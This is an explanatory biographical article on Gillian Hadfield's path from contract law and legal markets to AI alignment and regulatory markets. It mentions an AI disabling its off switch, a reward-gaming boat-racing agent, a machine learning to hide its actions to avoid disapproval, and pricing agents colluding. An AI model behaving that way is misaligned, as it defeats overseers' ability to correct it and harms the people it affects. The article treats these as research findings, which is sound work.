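# Gillian Hadfield: a career from law and economics to AI alignment and governance

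## What did Gillian Hadfield do before she worked on AI?

Gillian Hadfield, a Canadian economist and legal scholar, is the Bloomberg Distinguished Professor of AI Alignment and Governance at Johns Hopkins University, with appointments in its School of Government and Policy and its computer science department. She studies how to make AI systems do what people want and follow a society's rules, and how governments can regulate the companies that build them.

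Hadfield worked for nearly three decades on contracts, courts, the price of lawyers and what law is before she turned to AI. According to her CV of February 2026, she earned an honours degree from Queen's University in Ontario in 1983 and won the medal in economics. She then went to Stanford, where she earned a law degree in 1988 and a doctorate in economics in 1990. Between the two Stanford degrees, she clerked for a year for Patricia Wald, then chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington. Her doctoral thesis was on commitment in long-term contracts, and her committee members were the game theorist Paul Milgrom, Kenneth Arrow, who had won the Nobel prize in economics in 1972, and A. Mitchell Polinsky, an economist who works on law.

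With both degrees, Hadfield could have joined an economics department, but she chose a law school, for reasons she explained to Patel in *Interview with Gillian Hadfield* (2025). Reading John Rawls's theory of justice as an undergraduate had made her want to know how to organise just institutions, and she wanted to study that question with formal methods. But economic theory was starting to become more mathematical, and although she liked the mathematics, she thought it missed the issues that interested her. She expected more freedom in a law school, and says she found it.

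She taught law at Berkeley from 1990 to 1994, at the University of Toronto from 1995 to 2001, and at the University of Southern California (USC) from 2001 to 2018. USC also made her a professor of economics in 2005.

### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield's field was law and economics, the study of legal rules and institutions using economic tools such as game theory and the analysis of incentives. A researcher in this field might study how a rule about broken contracts affects the behavior of people who know it. Her first large subject was incomplete contracts, which don't specify what should happen in some situations that may arise. Almost every long-term contract is incomplete, because nobody can foresee twenty years of business and writing down even the foreseeable cases can cost more than it is worth.

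Her 1990 article in the *Stanford Law Review*, "Problematic Relations", applied the idea to franchising. A franchisor, such as a fast-food chain, lets a franchisee use its name and methods. The franchisee pays to build and run an outlet and gives the franchisor a share of the sales. The contract fixes the fees and the term but usually leaves much else to the franchisor, including how the product will change and how close the next outlet can be.

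Those gaps matter because the franchisee has already spent the money, and a restaurant built to one chain's design is worth much less to anyone else. In a hypothetical example, an outlet sells $1,000,000 a year and pays a 5% royalty, or $50,000. The franchisor then licenses a second outlet nearby, and each sells $700,000. The franchisor's total royalties rise to $70,000, while the first franchisee loses 30% of its sales and cannot move its investment elsewhere.

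A court that reads only the contract's text will find nothing that forbids the second outlet. Hadfield thought courts gave too much weight to the franchisor's business judgment and too little to the implied promise the franchisee relied on when investing, which was that the franchisor would not use its discretion to strip the investment of its value. She wanted judges to fill the gaps in the contract by looking at how the relationship works and what each side had relied on, using the duty of good faith that is already implied in contracts by law. Franchisors still need some control, since one dirty restaurant harms the whole chain's reputation, so courts have to distinguish enforcing standards from exploiting franchisees.

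Many scholars of contract law resist this. They say that judges know little about fast food, and that businesses are better served by a court that enforces the words on the page, because they can then plan around those words. The objection is serious, and Hadfield herself examined the limits of judges' competence in a 1994 article on interpreting incomplete contracts. The disagreement is over whether a court's mistakes in filling gaps do more damage than letting one party exploit those gaps. Much later, she applied the same idea to the instructions people give AI systems.

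### The market for lawyers

Courts can fill gaps only for people who can afford to go to court, and in *The Price of Law* (2000) Hadfield asked why lawyers are so expensive. Economists usually answered that the profession limits who may practise, and the scarcity pushes up fees. She put more weight on the nature of legal work, in which specialisation and mental skill bring increasing returns, so the best lawyers can charge far more than good ones.

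Other features of the market have the same effect. In a passage from *The Atlantic* that Longreads carried in *What Lawyers Have in Common with Auto Mechanics and Dentists* (2014), Michael Zuckerman explained her point about clients by comparing legal work to car repair. A client cannot verify how many hours a case needs, just as a driver cannot verify how many parts need replacing. Clients can also rationally spend more than a claim is worth. If a client has paid $60,000 to pursue a $100,000 claim and the lawyer now says another $60,000 will win it, paying is still the rational choice, because the first $60,000 is gone either way. And clients cannot take the dispute to a rival system, because only the courts can compel the other side to answer, and lawyers run the courts.

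Companies and individuals hire from the same pool of lawyers, and companies can pay more, which draws skilled lawyers towards business disputes and away from divorces, evictions and debts. If Hadfield is right about the causes, making it easier to enter the profession would not fix this on its own.

Eight years later, in *Legal Barriers to Innovation* (2008), Hadfield argued that business clients were losing out too. In the United States, state courts and lawyers' bar associations decide who may sell legal services and how, and she maintained that this control over corporate legal markets was becoming more costly. The A2J Clinic Library, an online collection on access to justice, quotes her as attributing the rise in costs mainly to procedural complexity rooted in lawyers' own habits of reasoning and resolving disputes. Professional control is harder to defend for corporate clients, because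 they employ their own lawyers and can judge what they buy far better than a tenant facing eviction can.

Like Hadfield's, the lawyers' case begins from the fact that clients cannot judge legal work. Somebody competent therefore has to vouch for it, and a bad adviser can do irreversible harm, as when a missed deadline ends a claim. Lawyers also owe duties of confidence and loyalty to clients and of candour to courts, while an outside investor owes none of these and may press for whatever pays. For that reason, the American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to share fees with non-lawyers or to let them own part of a law firm. The constitutional argument is that lawyers defend people against the state, which is a reason to keep the state from controlling them.

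Hadfield accepts that legal services need regulation but disputes who should write it. She thinks bar associations and courts are poorly equipped to work out how a ban on outside capital affects prices or innovation. In *Gillian Hadfield on Right-Regulating Legal Markets*, she says that learning to "think like a lawyer" is poor preparation for designing economic infrastructure.

She developed the point about ownership in her 2014 article *The Cost of Law*. She argued that bans on corporate practice deprive the legal industry of scale, data analysis, process engineering and outside capital, which lower costs in other industries. She pointed to the United Kingdom, where companies may practise law, as a place where these benefits had appeared. The comparison is good evidence that such companies can exist without wrecking the profession, but weaker evidence about prices, because Britain also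 differs from America in legal aid and in who pays the winner's costs.

Hadfield had a connection to the industry that stood to gain. From 2011 to 2021 she sat on the legal advisory council of LegalZoom, which sells legal documents and services online. *Everybody Wants to Rule the World* (2016), a column in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, suggested that the role might partly inform her views on a system run by lawyers and judges. But she had published her main arguments before 2011, so the role cannot have been their source.

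Hadfield had a chance to help change the rules in Utah, where she served on the task force on regulatory reform that the state's Supreme Court and bar set up (2018–19), and then on the task force that worked on carrying out the reform (2019–20). In August 2020 the court opened a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which businesses with non-lawyer owners, and services that rely on software or on people without a law licence, could apply to offer legal help. A new office under the court watched for harm to customers. The scheme closely follows the approach she favoured, in which providers are admitted under supervision and the regulator looks at results. It is harder to say how much of the design was hers, since a justice of the court and a former president of the bar led the first task force.

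### What law is for

Judging whether a legal system works well requires some account of its purpose, which economists had mostly not given. As Hadfield remarked in *Legal Markets* (2019), they take an effective legal system for granted and build their theories of exchange on it. She and Barry Weingast, a political scientist at Stanford, tried to supply the missing theory in *What is Law?*, which they circulated in 2011 and published in 2012.

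Hadfield and Weingast defined law in a way that doesn't require a government or police. In their account, a group has legal order when an identifiable institution deliberately classifies some actions as wrongful, and people largely avoid those actions as a result. Most economists instead defined law as the rules that a government enforces. The word "deliberately" separates law from custom, which develops without anyone choosing it. Medieval Iceland and California during the Gold Rush had recognisable law without central enforcement, and Hadfield and Weingast wanted to know how that could work.

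Their model has one seller and two buyers, who pay in advance. No court can punish the seller, so the buyers' only weapon is to stop buying for a while. Suppose the price is 10 and honest delivery costs the seller 6, for a profit of 4 on each sale. By cheating one buyer the seller saves the 6. Over two periods, and counting money next period as equal to money now, the seller's profits look like this:

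| What happens | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller is honest with both buyers | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| The seller cheats one buyer, and only that buyer boycotts | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| The seller cheats one buyer, and both boycott | 14 | 0 | 14 |

If only one buyer would boycott, the seller earns more by cheating (18) than by delivering honestly (16). If both would, cheating no longer pays. In general, let P be the price, c the cost of honest delivery and δ the weight that the seller gives to next period's money. A boycott deters cheating only if both buyers join it when c is between δP/(1+δ) and 2δP/(1+2δ). In this example, δ is 1 and the limits are 5 and about 6.7, so the cost of 6 falls between them.

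The cheated buyer therefore needs the other buyer's help, which might not come for two reasons. The first is that the buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating. A factory that keeps no spare stock regards a delivery two days late as ruinous, while one with a full warehouse hardly notices. Earlier models of merchants' boycotts, including a well-known one by Milgrom, Weingast and the economic historian Douglass North, were built on the assumption that everyone agrees on who cheated. Hadfield and Weingast treated disagreement as normal and even useful, since people who discover new ways of doing business will value things differently from their neighbours.

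The remedy is what Hadfield now calls a classification institution, a body or practice that determines for the group which acts are acceptable. Village elders, a merchants' guild or a supreme court can do this, even without the power to punish. The institution publicly announces whether an act was wrongful, so everyone knows what everyone else will treat as a reason to boycott.

The other obstacle is that a buyer who was not cheated loses a purchase by joining the boycott and gets nothing back from the seller. Suppose the goods are worth 16 to each buyer and cost 10, and the seller has a chance to cheat a given buyer one time in four. A buyer who puts up with the cheating still gains an average of 2 per period (three quarters of 16, minus 10). Now suppose the institution condemns three quarters of the acts that this buyer would call cheating. If the threat of a boycott stops those acts, the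 average gain rises to 5. A buyer who joins a boycott gives up one period's gain of 2. If the buyer stays out, the seller and the other buyer will conclude that this buyer no longer finds the institution's rulings worth defending. The threat then collapses and the buyer loses the extra 3 in every later period, so it is in the buyer's own interest to join.

Although no one in the model cares about fairness, Hadfield and Weingast derived from this several features that legal philosophers associate with the rule of law. The rulings must be general and fairly stable so that buyers can predict whether the system will protect them in future deals. They must come from a neutral source, because nobody can predict another buyer's private reasoning. When rules conflict, someone must make the final decision. People also need a way to present their own view of a wrong to the institution, or they will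 stop expecting its rulings to match their interests.

The model has limits, some of which the two authors pointed out. They proved that such a legal order can last once it exists, but left open how one starts. They also suspected that it could tolerate only limited ambiguity, because if buyers often read a ruling differently, nobody could tell whether a missed boycott was an honest mistake. The rules also need to protect only the people whose help is required to deter the seller. If two nobles can do that by themselves, the rules may ignore a peasant's losses entirely, so a legal order in this model can be stable and deeply unjust. Truth on the Market's *What is Law?* places the article in a wider project of separating the idea of law from the state. The model supports that separation in principle, but it assumes two buyers who see everything the seller does, so it gives little reason to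 think that a large society could do without police.

### *Rules for a Flat World*

Hadfield came to use a broader term, normative social order, for a state in which a group shares and enforces standards of acceptable behaviour. Her book *Rules for a Flat World* (2017) is about how such orders change. In Patel's interview she retold its central argument through a story about a bow maker. A small group has a rule against sitting under a tree while others work. The group prospers, which allows people to specialise. One day the bow maker stops making bows and sits watching apprentices make them. The old rule does not settle whether this is laziness or a new kind of work that the group should approve of, so somebody has to decide.

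A group with stable rules produces more, and growth brings new goods and occupations, which raise cases that the existing rules do not cover. Hadfield sees elders, chieftains, councils, kings, parliaments and juries as successive responses to this problem, with each society building more elaborate ways to classify conduct as its economy grew more complex. But kings and parliaments also arose through conquest and struggles over taxes, and a new institution may serve whoever won rather than the group's need for clear rules.

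Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure and the New Economy*, a 2012 forerunner of the book, argued that global markets and the internet had changed both the kind and the amount of law that businesses need. In a reply, *Impediments to Innovation in Legal Infrastructure*, the economist Roger Noll summed up her case as being that standard legal solutions fit fast-moving global business less and less well, and that the profession had been slow to adapt. Hadfield uses "legal infrastructure" to mean the rules, institutions and processes through which a society makes and carries out its substantive legal rules. Most of today's legal infrastructure developed for national economies of factories and mass production. A company with suppliers in a dozen countries has to work with a dozen such systems, and billions of people in poor countries trade and settle disputes with hardly any access to formal law.

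Hadfield's answer was to bring competition into rule-making itself. She made the case again in *More Markets, More Justice* (2019), in which she described people and organisations choosing among providers of rules and dispute resolution that compete on cost and quality. She added that legal rules need special protection in such a market. In the book, this idea became the regulatory market, where private regulators compete for business under government licence. She later proposed the same scheme for AI.

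## How did she come to AI alignment, and what does she think it requires?

Around the time her book came out, Hadfield started talking about AI with her son Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a Berkeley researcher working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people want. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* describes a result from his 2017 paper "The Off-Switch Game". He and three colleagues proved that an AI whose only goal is to finish a task tends to disable its own off switch, because somebody might press it by mistake.

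In her interview with Patel, Hadfield dated the first of these conversations to 2016 or 2017. Alignment was then a small field, and its researchers worried mostly about a single superintelligent machine taking over the world. She did not know whether anyone could build such a machine, but she noticed that computer scientists were "reinventing everything". They were asking how to make one agent serve another's goals and how to combine the wishes of many people, and economists had worked on both questions for decades. She had already learned the game theory she needed during her doctorate. She does not program, but both her sons were in computer science, so she could ask them all her basic questions.

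### The reward function as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) built an argument on this overlap in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They started from the reward function, which sets how many points a learning system earns for each action in each situation. The system learns whatever behaviour earns the most points. OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for its score. The system learned to score highly by circling around a few targets, and it never finished the race.

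Hadfield told Patel that economists used to think bad contracts should have been designed better, which is how many people react to the boat. The boat's designers could have done better by rewarding winning, but her field had learned that nobody can specify the right reward for every case. The ideal contract would state what a worker earns for every action in every situation. Real contracts fall short for the same reasons franchise contracts do, and also because courts cannot verify some things that matter a great deal. People also sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later.

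Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. Designers overlook side effects, engineering time is expensive, and nobody yet knows how to turn some goals into a signal a machine can learn from. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that wrong rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should plan for them.

They pointed out an obvious weakness in the analogy. A worker has interests of their own and needs a reason to put the employer's first, but a machine has only the goal its designer gave it. They answered that the machine pursues that goal as written, so if the goal differs from what the designer wanted, the machine and the designer are in conflict, much as a worker and an employer can be.

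Some results from economics then carry over directly. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who had been on Hadfield's thesis committee, showed that strong rewards for a task that is easy to measure can worsen performance on one that is hard to measure. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they spend less time on creative problem-solving. The same problem arises with self-driving cars, because it is easy to reward arrival time but hard to reward courtesy to other drivers. Designers may therefore get better driving overall if they reward speed less than they could.

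The main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, somebody puts a vase of water in its path. The robot's reward depends only on the boxes it carries, so it knocks over the vase.

This is hard to patch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trip takes 10 seconds on the straight path and 12 seconds around the vase. In an hour the robot can move 360 boxes on the straight path or 300 going around, so at one point per box it goes straight. A designer who thinks of vases can subtract 100 points for breaking one. The straight path is then worth 260 points, and the robot goes around. But the penalty doesn't protect a laptop or a sleeping cat. It also wrongly sends the robot the slower way if the boxes hold urgent medical equipment and nobody cares about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield complicated the case further by supposing that the patients believe the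 vase is sacred and that breaking it will make them less likely to recover.

The robot has only its points to go by, but a hired worker would walk around the vase even if her contract said nothing about it. At 10 cents a box, the straight path would earn her $6 more in the hour. But she knows she might have to pay for the vase, lose the job or get a bad reputation, and she would probably feel ashamed. Lawyers would say the contract has an implied term against breaking things. Law and custom supply that term, and both sides could count on it when they made the agreement. The worker can usually tell when the term no longer applies, as with the medical equipment, and in a hard case she can ask somebody with authority.

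Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted machines that can learn how a particular community judges actions and predict its judgment in a new case. They did not propose giving the robot a list of a society's norms, because they thought writing one was as impossible as writing a complete contract. They distinguished their approach from learning individual people's preferences, which most alignment research was then trying to do, because a norm is a pattern in how a group behaves and what it punishes.

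This leaves the problem of how to motivate the machine. Fines and dismissal don't deter a robot, and the two authors admitted that such penalties would be hard to transfer. They suggested an artificial version of guilt, in which the machine counts a loss whenever it predicts that people would judge its action wrongful. But somebody has to choose the size of that loss and could get it wrong, as with any other reward. A machine that minimises expected disapproval might also learn to hide what it does. They offered their central claim, that any robust solution needs this outside structure, as a conjecture. The vase example makes it plausible but doesn't prove it.

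The vase example is also dated, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including many descriptions of broken vases. The harder cases now are norms that are local, recent or unwritten.

### Whose rules should an AI follow?

The robot lacks what Hadfield calls normative competence, the ability to predict what a community will judge acceptable and act accordingly. An agent could have this skill without knowing any particular community's rules in advance, as a sensible person does on the first day in a new country. According to Vector Institute's *Gillian K. Hadfield*, she believes that everything distinguishing humans from their primate ancestors is rooted in classifying behaviour as acceptable or not and getting third parties to enforce the classification.

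Her definition of alignment follows from this. She told Patel that she had recently heard Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, define alignment at a conference as doing what the designer or owner intended, which she found very narrow. If a product doesn't do what its buyer wants, the buyer stops using it, so the market already deals with much of that problem, but not with harm to everyone else. A company's pricing agent could do exactly what the company wants and still fix prices with a rival's agent. Hadfield therefore asks whether an AI system is aligned with the rules that make a society work, including those on fraud, contracts, property and competition.

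The narrow definition covers a necessary step, since a developer who cannot make a system do what the developer intends cannot make it obey competition law either. But a system that does what its developer intends won't necessarily obey the law, and Hadfield's point becomes more important as people let AI agents buy, sell and make decisions on their own.

Hadfield also differs from the many researchers who want AI systems to be moral agents. She told Patel that morality is "a classification scheme" on which people coordinate, so a machine needs to predict how its community reasons about hard questions. On this view, an AI judge could not justify a ruling by being closer to the correct answer. A social order lasts only while most people choose to support it, and they have to be able to follow the reasons for a ruling and find them fair. This is why she prefers the term "justifiable AI" to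 "explainable AI".

One objection to Hadfield's view is that communities can be wrong. Many societies classified slavery as acceptable, and a normatively competent machine in one of them would have learned to go along with it. Like the model in *What is Law?*, her view can explain why such an order lasted, but it gives no grounds for calling it wrong.

*The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) raises a related worry about norm-following machines in general. Some researchers train agents on texts that exemplify a society's norms, such as children's stories, but stories from even ten years ago may reflect ideas about parenting that people have since dropped. Robots that cannot keep up could prolong norms that were dying out. This is less of a problem for Hadfield's approach, because her machines are supposed to learn from what people enforce now, but her approach does not avoid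 it entirely. Norms often change because some people break them and get away with it, and a machine that reliably complies will not contribute to change in this way.

Patel pressed her on why AI should copy the way human societies work at all, when doing so might make it lose what algorithms are good at or pick up human habits such as lying. He also asked whether anyone could show that alignment is impossible without such institutions.

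Hadfield replied that her claim was instrumental, meaning that human institutions do a job, not that they are good. Like the buyers in her boycott model, people need shared rules to protect themselves, so they will want AI agents to follow those rules for the same reason that a club turns away applicants who don't know how to behave. She also predicted that a community of only AI agents would invent rules if the agents gained from specialising and trading with each other, though its institutions might look quite different from ours.

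That explains well why people would want AI to fit in, but it does not show that nothing else would work. It also depends on agents needing each other, because, as she said plainly, they otherwise have no reason to keep up a shared order. She told Patel that "we're cooked" if AI development leads to a single superintelligence that needs nobody.

### Why pointless rules might help

Communities have many rules that seem to have no purpose, such as which hand to eat with or what to wear on one's head. Hadfield and her co-authors call these "silly rules". A machine that reasoned only about harm would ignore them, so it matters whether they do anything useful.

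Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in a simulation, published in *PNAS* in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. They had described the design in a 2021 preprint, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, move around a grid and eat berries worth 4 points each. One colour of berry is poisonous and cuts the value of later berries to 1 point. The poison takes 100 time steps to act, so an agent has trouble working out which berry did the harm.

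Agents can also punish each other with a beam. The punisher loses 20 points and the target loses 35. An agent that eats a taboo berry changes colour, which only the other agents can see. Punishing a marked agent earns the punisher 15 points instead, but the group still loses 20 points each time because the target loses 35. The researchers compared a world without taboos, one with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and one that also had a taboo on a harmless berry.

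The agents did better with the useful taboo than with none, even counting what they lost through punishment, and better still when the researchers added the pointless taboo. Köster and colleagues explained that agents must learn to avoid each berry separately but can use the same skill to spot and punish offenders under every taboo. A second taboo gives them more practice at punishing, and once punishment is reliable, each agent learns more easily what to avoid. In a first version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) found the advantage in the middle stages of learning. This fits the explanation, since practice helps agents less once they have mastered the skill.

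The experiment is evidence that a pointless rule can help a group under conditions the researchers chose. They fixed the rules in advance, marked every offender and rewarded agents for punishing them. Unlike a language model, the agents started with no knowledge. Google DeepMind presented the work as a way to study how human culture evolves, and it gives no direct evidence about the behaviour of AI products. For alignment, it suggests only that a designer should hesitate before building a machine that dismisses arbitrary rules as irrelevant.

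### Judging facts and judging violations

Hadfield co-wrote a study, closer to real products, of how people teach machines to apply rules. Suppose an apartment building bans large dogs. A developer could ask people whether the dog in each photo is large, train a model on their answers, and have the software report a violation whenever the model finds a large dog. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking people directly whether the dog breaks the rule.

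They wrote four simple codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartments and online comments. Each code named three features, such as high sugar content. They collected 2,000 images or texts for each code, and 20 people labelled each item in each of two conditions. In the factual condition, people said whether each feature was present, and the researchers used their answers to work out whether the item broke the code. In the normative condition, people read the code and said whether the item broke it.

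People were more lenient when they judged violations, although logically the two methods should agree. The share of people whose answers implied a violation differed by an average of under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The two methods gave significantly different results on 37.8% of the meal images and 3.5% of the comments. A significant gap remained after the researchers told the factual group what the judgments were about, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school. They suggested that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could hurt somebody.

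Models trained on the factual answers were also harsher, more often predicting a violation where people saw none. They were less accurate at predicting people's judgments of violations. Discarding 50 to 95% of the training data reduced accuracy by about as much.

This matters for software that screens posts or supervises online exams, and Balagopalan and colleagues found a few cases where developers seem to have used factual labels for such purposes. But companies rarely disclose how they collect labels, so nobody knows how common the mistake is. The study used invented rules and workers from a single online platform, and a real moderator who has seen a thousand abusive comments might be less forgiving. It also tested only small classifiers, and a current language model that reads the whole rule before judging a case might behave differently.

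### Language models as newcomers

Hadfield's more recent experiments put language models into groups. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, had three models answer questions separately and then revise their answers over two rounds after reading each other's reasoning. On a test of common sense, all ten combinations of models did worse after the debate than if they had voted at the start, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. Results on school mathematics were mixed, with six combinations improving. Models were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other model agreed with them, and instructing them to maximise their score for correct answers did not prevent this. The three models were small even for 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but the study shows that a model can follow its group for bad reasons.

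A newcomer to a group has to tell which behaviour the group requires and which is merely common. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can do this. Two models discuss exam questions while following a hidden rule, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". A weaker third model joins them. If its message breaks the rule, the others withhold their reasoning and reply only "No response." The 48 rules are all arbitrary, so that the newcomer cannot rely on what it learned in training.

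Newcomers with only a memory of the last ten debates mostly failed to learn the rule. They did better with a "normative module", a separate component that works out the rule and edits the newcomer's messages to fit it. An earlier paper, *Normative Modules* (Trivedi and Hadfield, 2024), used this kind of component to help agents learn which of several institutions a group treats as authoritative, and those agents cooperated more stably.

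The researchers then gave the established models personal quirks that nobody enforced. Newcomers that followed the real rule better also copied the quirks more. To give copying a downside, the researchers capped messages at 200 words and introduced long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet. Small children copy fewer useless actions when copying has a large downside, but the newcomers did not cut back. With the strongest module, both their accuracy and their rule-following fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues concluded that the newcomers were imitating the group without understanding which behaviour it enforced.

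A larger test only partly supports that conclusion. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a model into a simulated café, shop or post office with five to nine scripted characters. The model has errands to run, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. A hidden rule, one of 50, might forbid a certain door or require people to queue in a zigzag. Anyone who breaks it gets a red X that everyone can see. After 200 steps, the model gets new errands and succeeds only if it uses what it has learned to finish them without a violation.

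| Who ran the errands | Success without a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule in advance | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each rule | 88.0% |

The fourth row is the most informative. GPT-5.6 Sol could follow nearly any rule once it knew it, so its difficulty was in discovering the rule. The human figure is a less useful comparison because it takes the best performance on each of 25 rules, and an average person would score lower.

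Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight rules it had mastered, after adding an irrelevant habit to all the scripted characters. The model still scored perfectly on six of the rules and never mistook the habit for the rule. So indiscriminate copying is not a fixed trait of language models. The difference may be due to the stronger model or to the red X, which is a much clearer signal than a refusal to answer.

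Models still learned poorly from others. They improved their guesses mostly after their own violations, less after seeing someone else's, and hardly at all from watching people comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred a rule that it must keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It then saw other characters break this rule 173 times without a penalty, but dropped it only after receiving a red X itself. A care robot that learned this way would have to offend residents to learn their norms.

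Real communities are harder in some respects, since their norms change and disapproval may be slow or silent, but they can also be easier because people will often explain a rule to a newcomer who asks. The researchers tried to train the missing skill into a small open model by having it choose permitted actions and judge the actions of others. The model's success rate on rules it had not seen rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching other characters.

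## What did she do at Toronto and OpenAI?

Hadfield left USC in 2018 and returned to the University of Toronto, where she had taught in the 1990s. She told Patel that she moved because she was starting to work on AI and had a chance to join the Vector Institute, where she could work with computer scientists. The university, industry, and the federal and provincial governments had set up Vector as an AI research centre a year earlier.

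She held posts in the law faculty and the business school. According to Gordon (2018), in *Toronto homecoming for renowned law and economics scholar*, her courses included contracts, the responsible development of AI, and a "Legal Design Lab" in which law students plan an app or service that fixes a problem in the legal system. Hadfield told Gordon that adapting law to AI was partly an engineering problem, because somebody had to work out how to build systems that can learn the rules. Her alignment papers from these years dealt with that problem, while most of her other work at Toronto was about how governments should regulate AI.

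### A new institute

In March 2019 Gerald Schwartz, head of the private equity firm Onex, and Heather Reisman, head of the bookseller Indigo, gave the University of Toronto $100 million. BNN Bloomberg's *Gerry Schwartz, Heather Reisman donate $100M to AI research* (2019) called it the largest gift in the university's history. The money went towards a building complex for AI scientists, biomedical researchers and start-ups, and a new Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. The university said the institute would study the ethical and social effects of AI and other new technologies. It made Hadfield the institute's first director in July 2019 (Goel and Regehr, *Appointment of Professor Gillian Hadfield as Director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute*, 2019), and she ran it until 2023.

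Hadfield (2019) argued in *How Toronto and Canada can lead global AI revolution for good* that such an institute was needed because society was only starting to deal with the privacy problems of social media platforms that were already 15 years old, while the companies behind them had moved on to facial recognition. She wanted the social sciences and humanities to catch up. In March 2020 the institute appointed a group of Toronto scholars to plan its research with her, among them Lisa Austin, a law professor who works on privacy.

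The institute's early announcements mostly cover people and plans, so they are a poor guide to what it achieved. Its clearest product in Hadfield's own work is her proposal for regulating AI through a market, which she first published under the names of the institute, Vector and OpenAI. While she was director, she also began co-chairing a World Economic Forum working group on global AI certification (2020–24), according to her CV. Certifiers check products against a standard and vouch for them, much as the private regulators in her proposal would, except that certification is usually voluntary for companies.

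From 2021 to 2023 Hadfield sat on the Canadian government's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence. In October 2022 the research organisation CIFAR named her one of eight new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which provide long-term research funding under the national AI strategy. She was the first social scientist at Vector to receive one, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Director Gillian Hadfield named Canada CIFAR AI Chair*. She held the chair until 2025.

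### Cooperation between AI companies

Hadfield was also a senior policy advisor to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. The best evidence of what she did there is the work she published with its staff. She wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) with Askell and Brundage, and all three gave OpenAI as their affiliation. The paper examines why AI companies might neglect safety even if all of them would prefer to be careful.

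Suppose two companies are building similar systems, and each could spend six months testing before release. If both test, neither falls behind. If only one tests, the other releases first and may win the customers, the data and the best researchers. Each may therefore skip the tests, although both would be better off if they both tested. Economists call this a collective action problem.

In most industries, customers, lawsuits and regulators push companies towards safety. Askell and colleagues thought these pressures were weaker in AI. Buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is, so they won't pay more for a safer one. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product, just as a car with bad brakes endangers pedestrians.

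They named five conditions that make cooperation more likely. In the example, the companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other to test, if both gain a lot when both test, if a company loses little when it tests and the other doesn't, if a company gains little by skipping the tests alone, and if both lose heavily when neither tests. Companies could improve these conditions by correcting false beliefs about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of their work to oversight and rewarding those who keep to safety standards.

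The argument depends on there being an advantage to being first, and Askell and colleagues admitted that there may not be one. A company that enters later can copy the leader's research and knows more about the market and the rules. They also assumed for most of the paper that companies care only about profit, though they didn't believe this and warned that treating companies this way could help make it true.

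In 2022 Hadfield and OpenAI staff also published a research agenda on the economic effects of models that write code. These publications record her and her co-authors' views, but not what she advised the company to do or whether it followed her advice.

### Regulation as a market

Unlike this voluntary cooperation, the scheme Hadfield proposed with Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, was compulsory. In a December 2019 preprint, they applied the regulatory market from *Rules for a Flat World* to AI.

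In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) worried about an imbalance of money and talent. In 2017 Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion. Very little money from any source went into inventing better ways to regulate AI. They expected that to change only if people could make a living from such work.

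They revised the proposal in a preprint, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), and published the final version in the law journal *Jurimetrics* in winter 2026. By then Clark was at Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would regulate. In the final version, Hadfield and Clark argued that existing approaches to AI have a technical deficit and a democratic deficit.

The technical deficit is a lack of detail about what an AI system must do. Under Canada's toy safety rules, by contrast, a doll fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Companies have no comparable test for whether their AI is "fair" or "explainable". Governments hope that industry standards bodies will supply the detail, but the main international standard on managing AI mostly requires a company to set its own objectives,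 assess its impacts and keep records.

If those bodies did fill in the detail, they would create the democratic deficit. Engineers employed by the regulated companies write most of the standards. That was acceptable for steam boilers in 1836, because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, but people disagree about what counts as discrimination by a hiring system. Societies normally settle such questions through legislatures and courts. The public can't easily read the standards either. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of them, under a licence that forbade sharing.

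Hadfield and Clark discuss China, which is a partial counterexample to the technical deficit. A Chinese standard requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and at most 5% of a set that it should answer. So a government can get precise requirements written quickly, although Hadfield and Clark add that nobody knows how these requirements affect the quality and cost of the systems.

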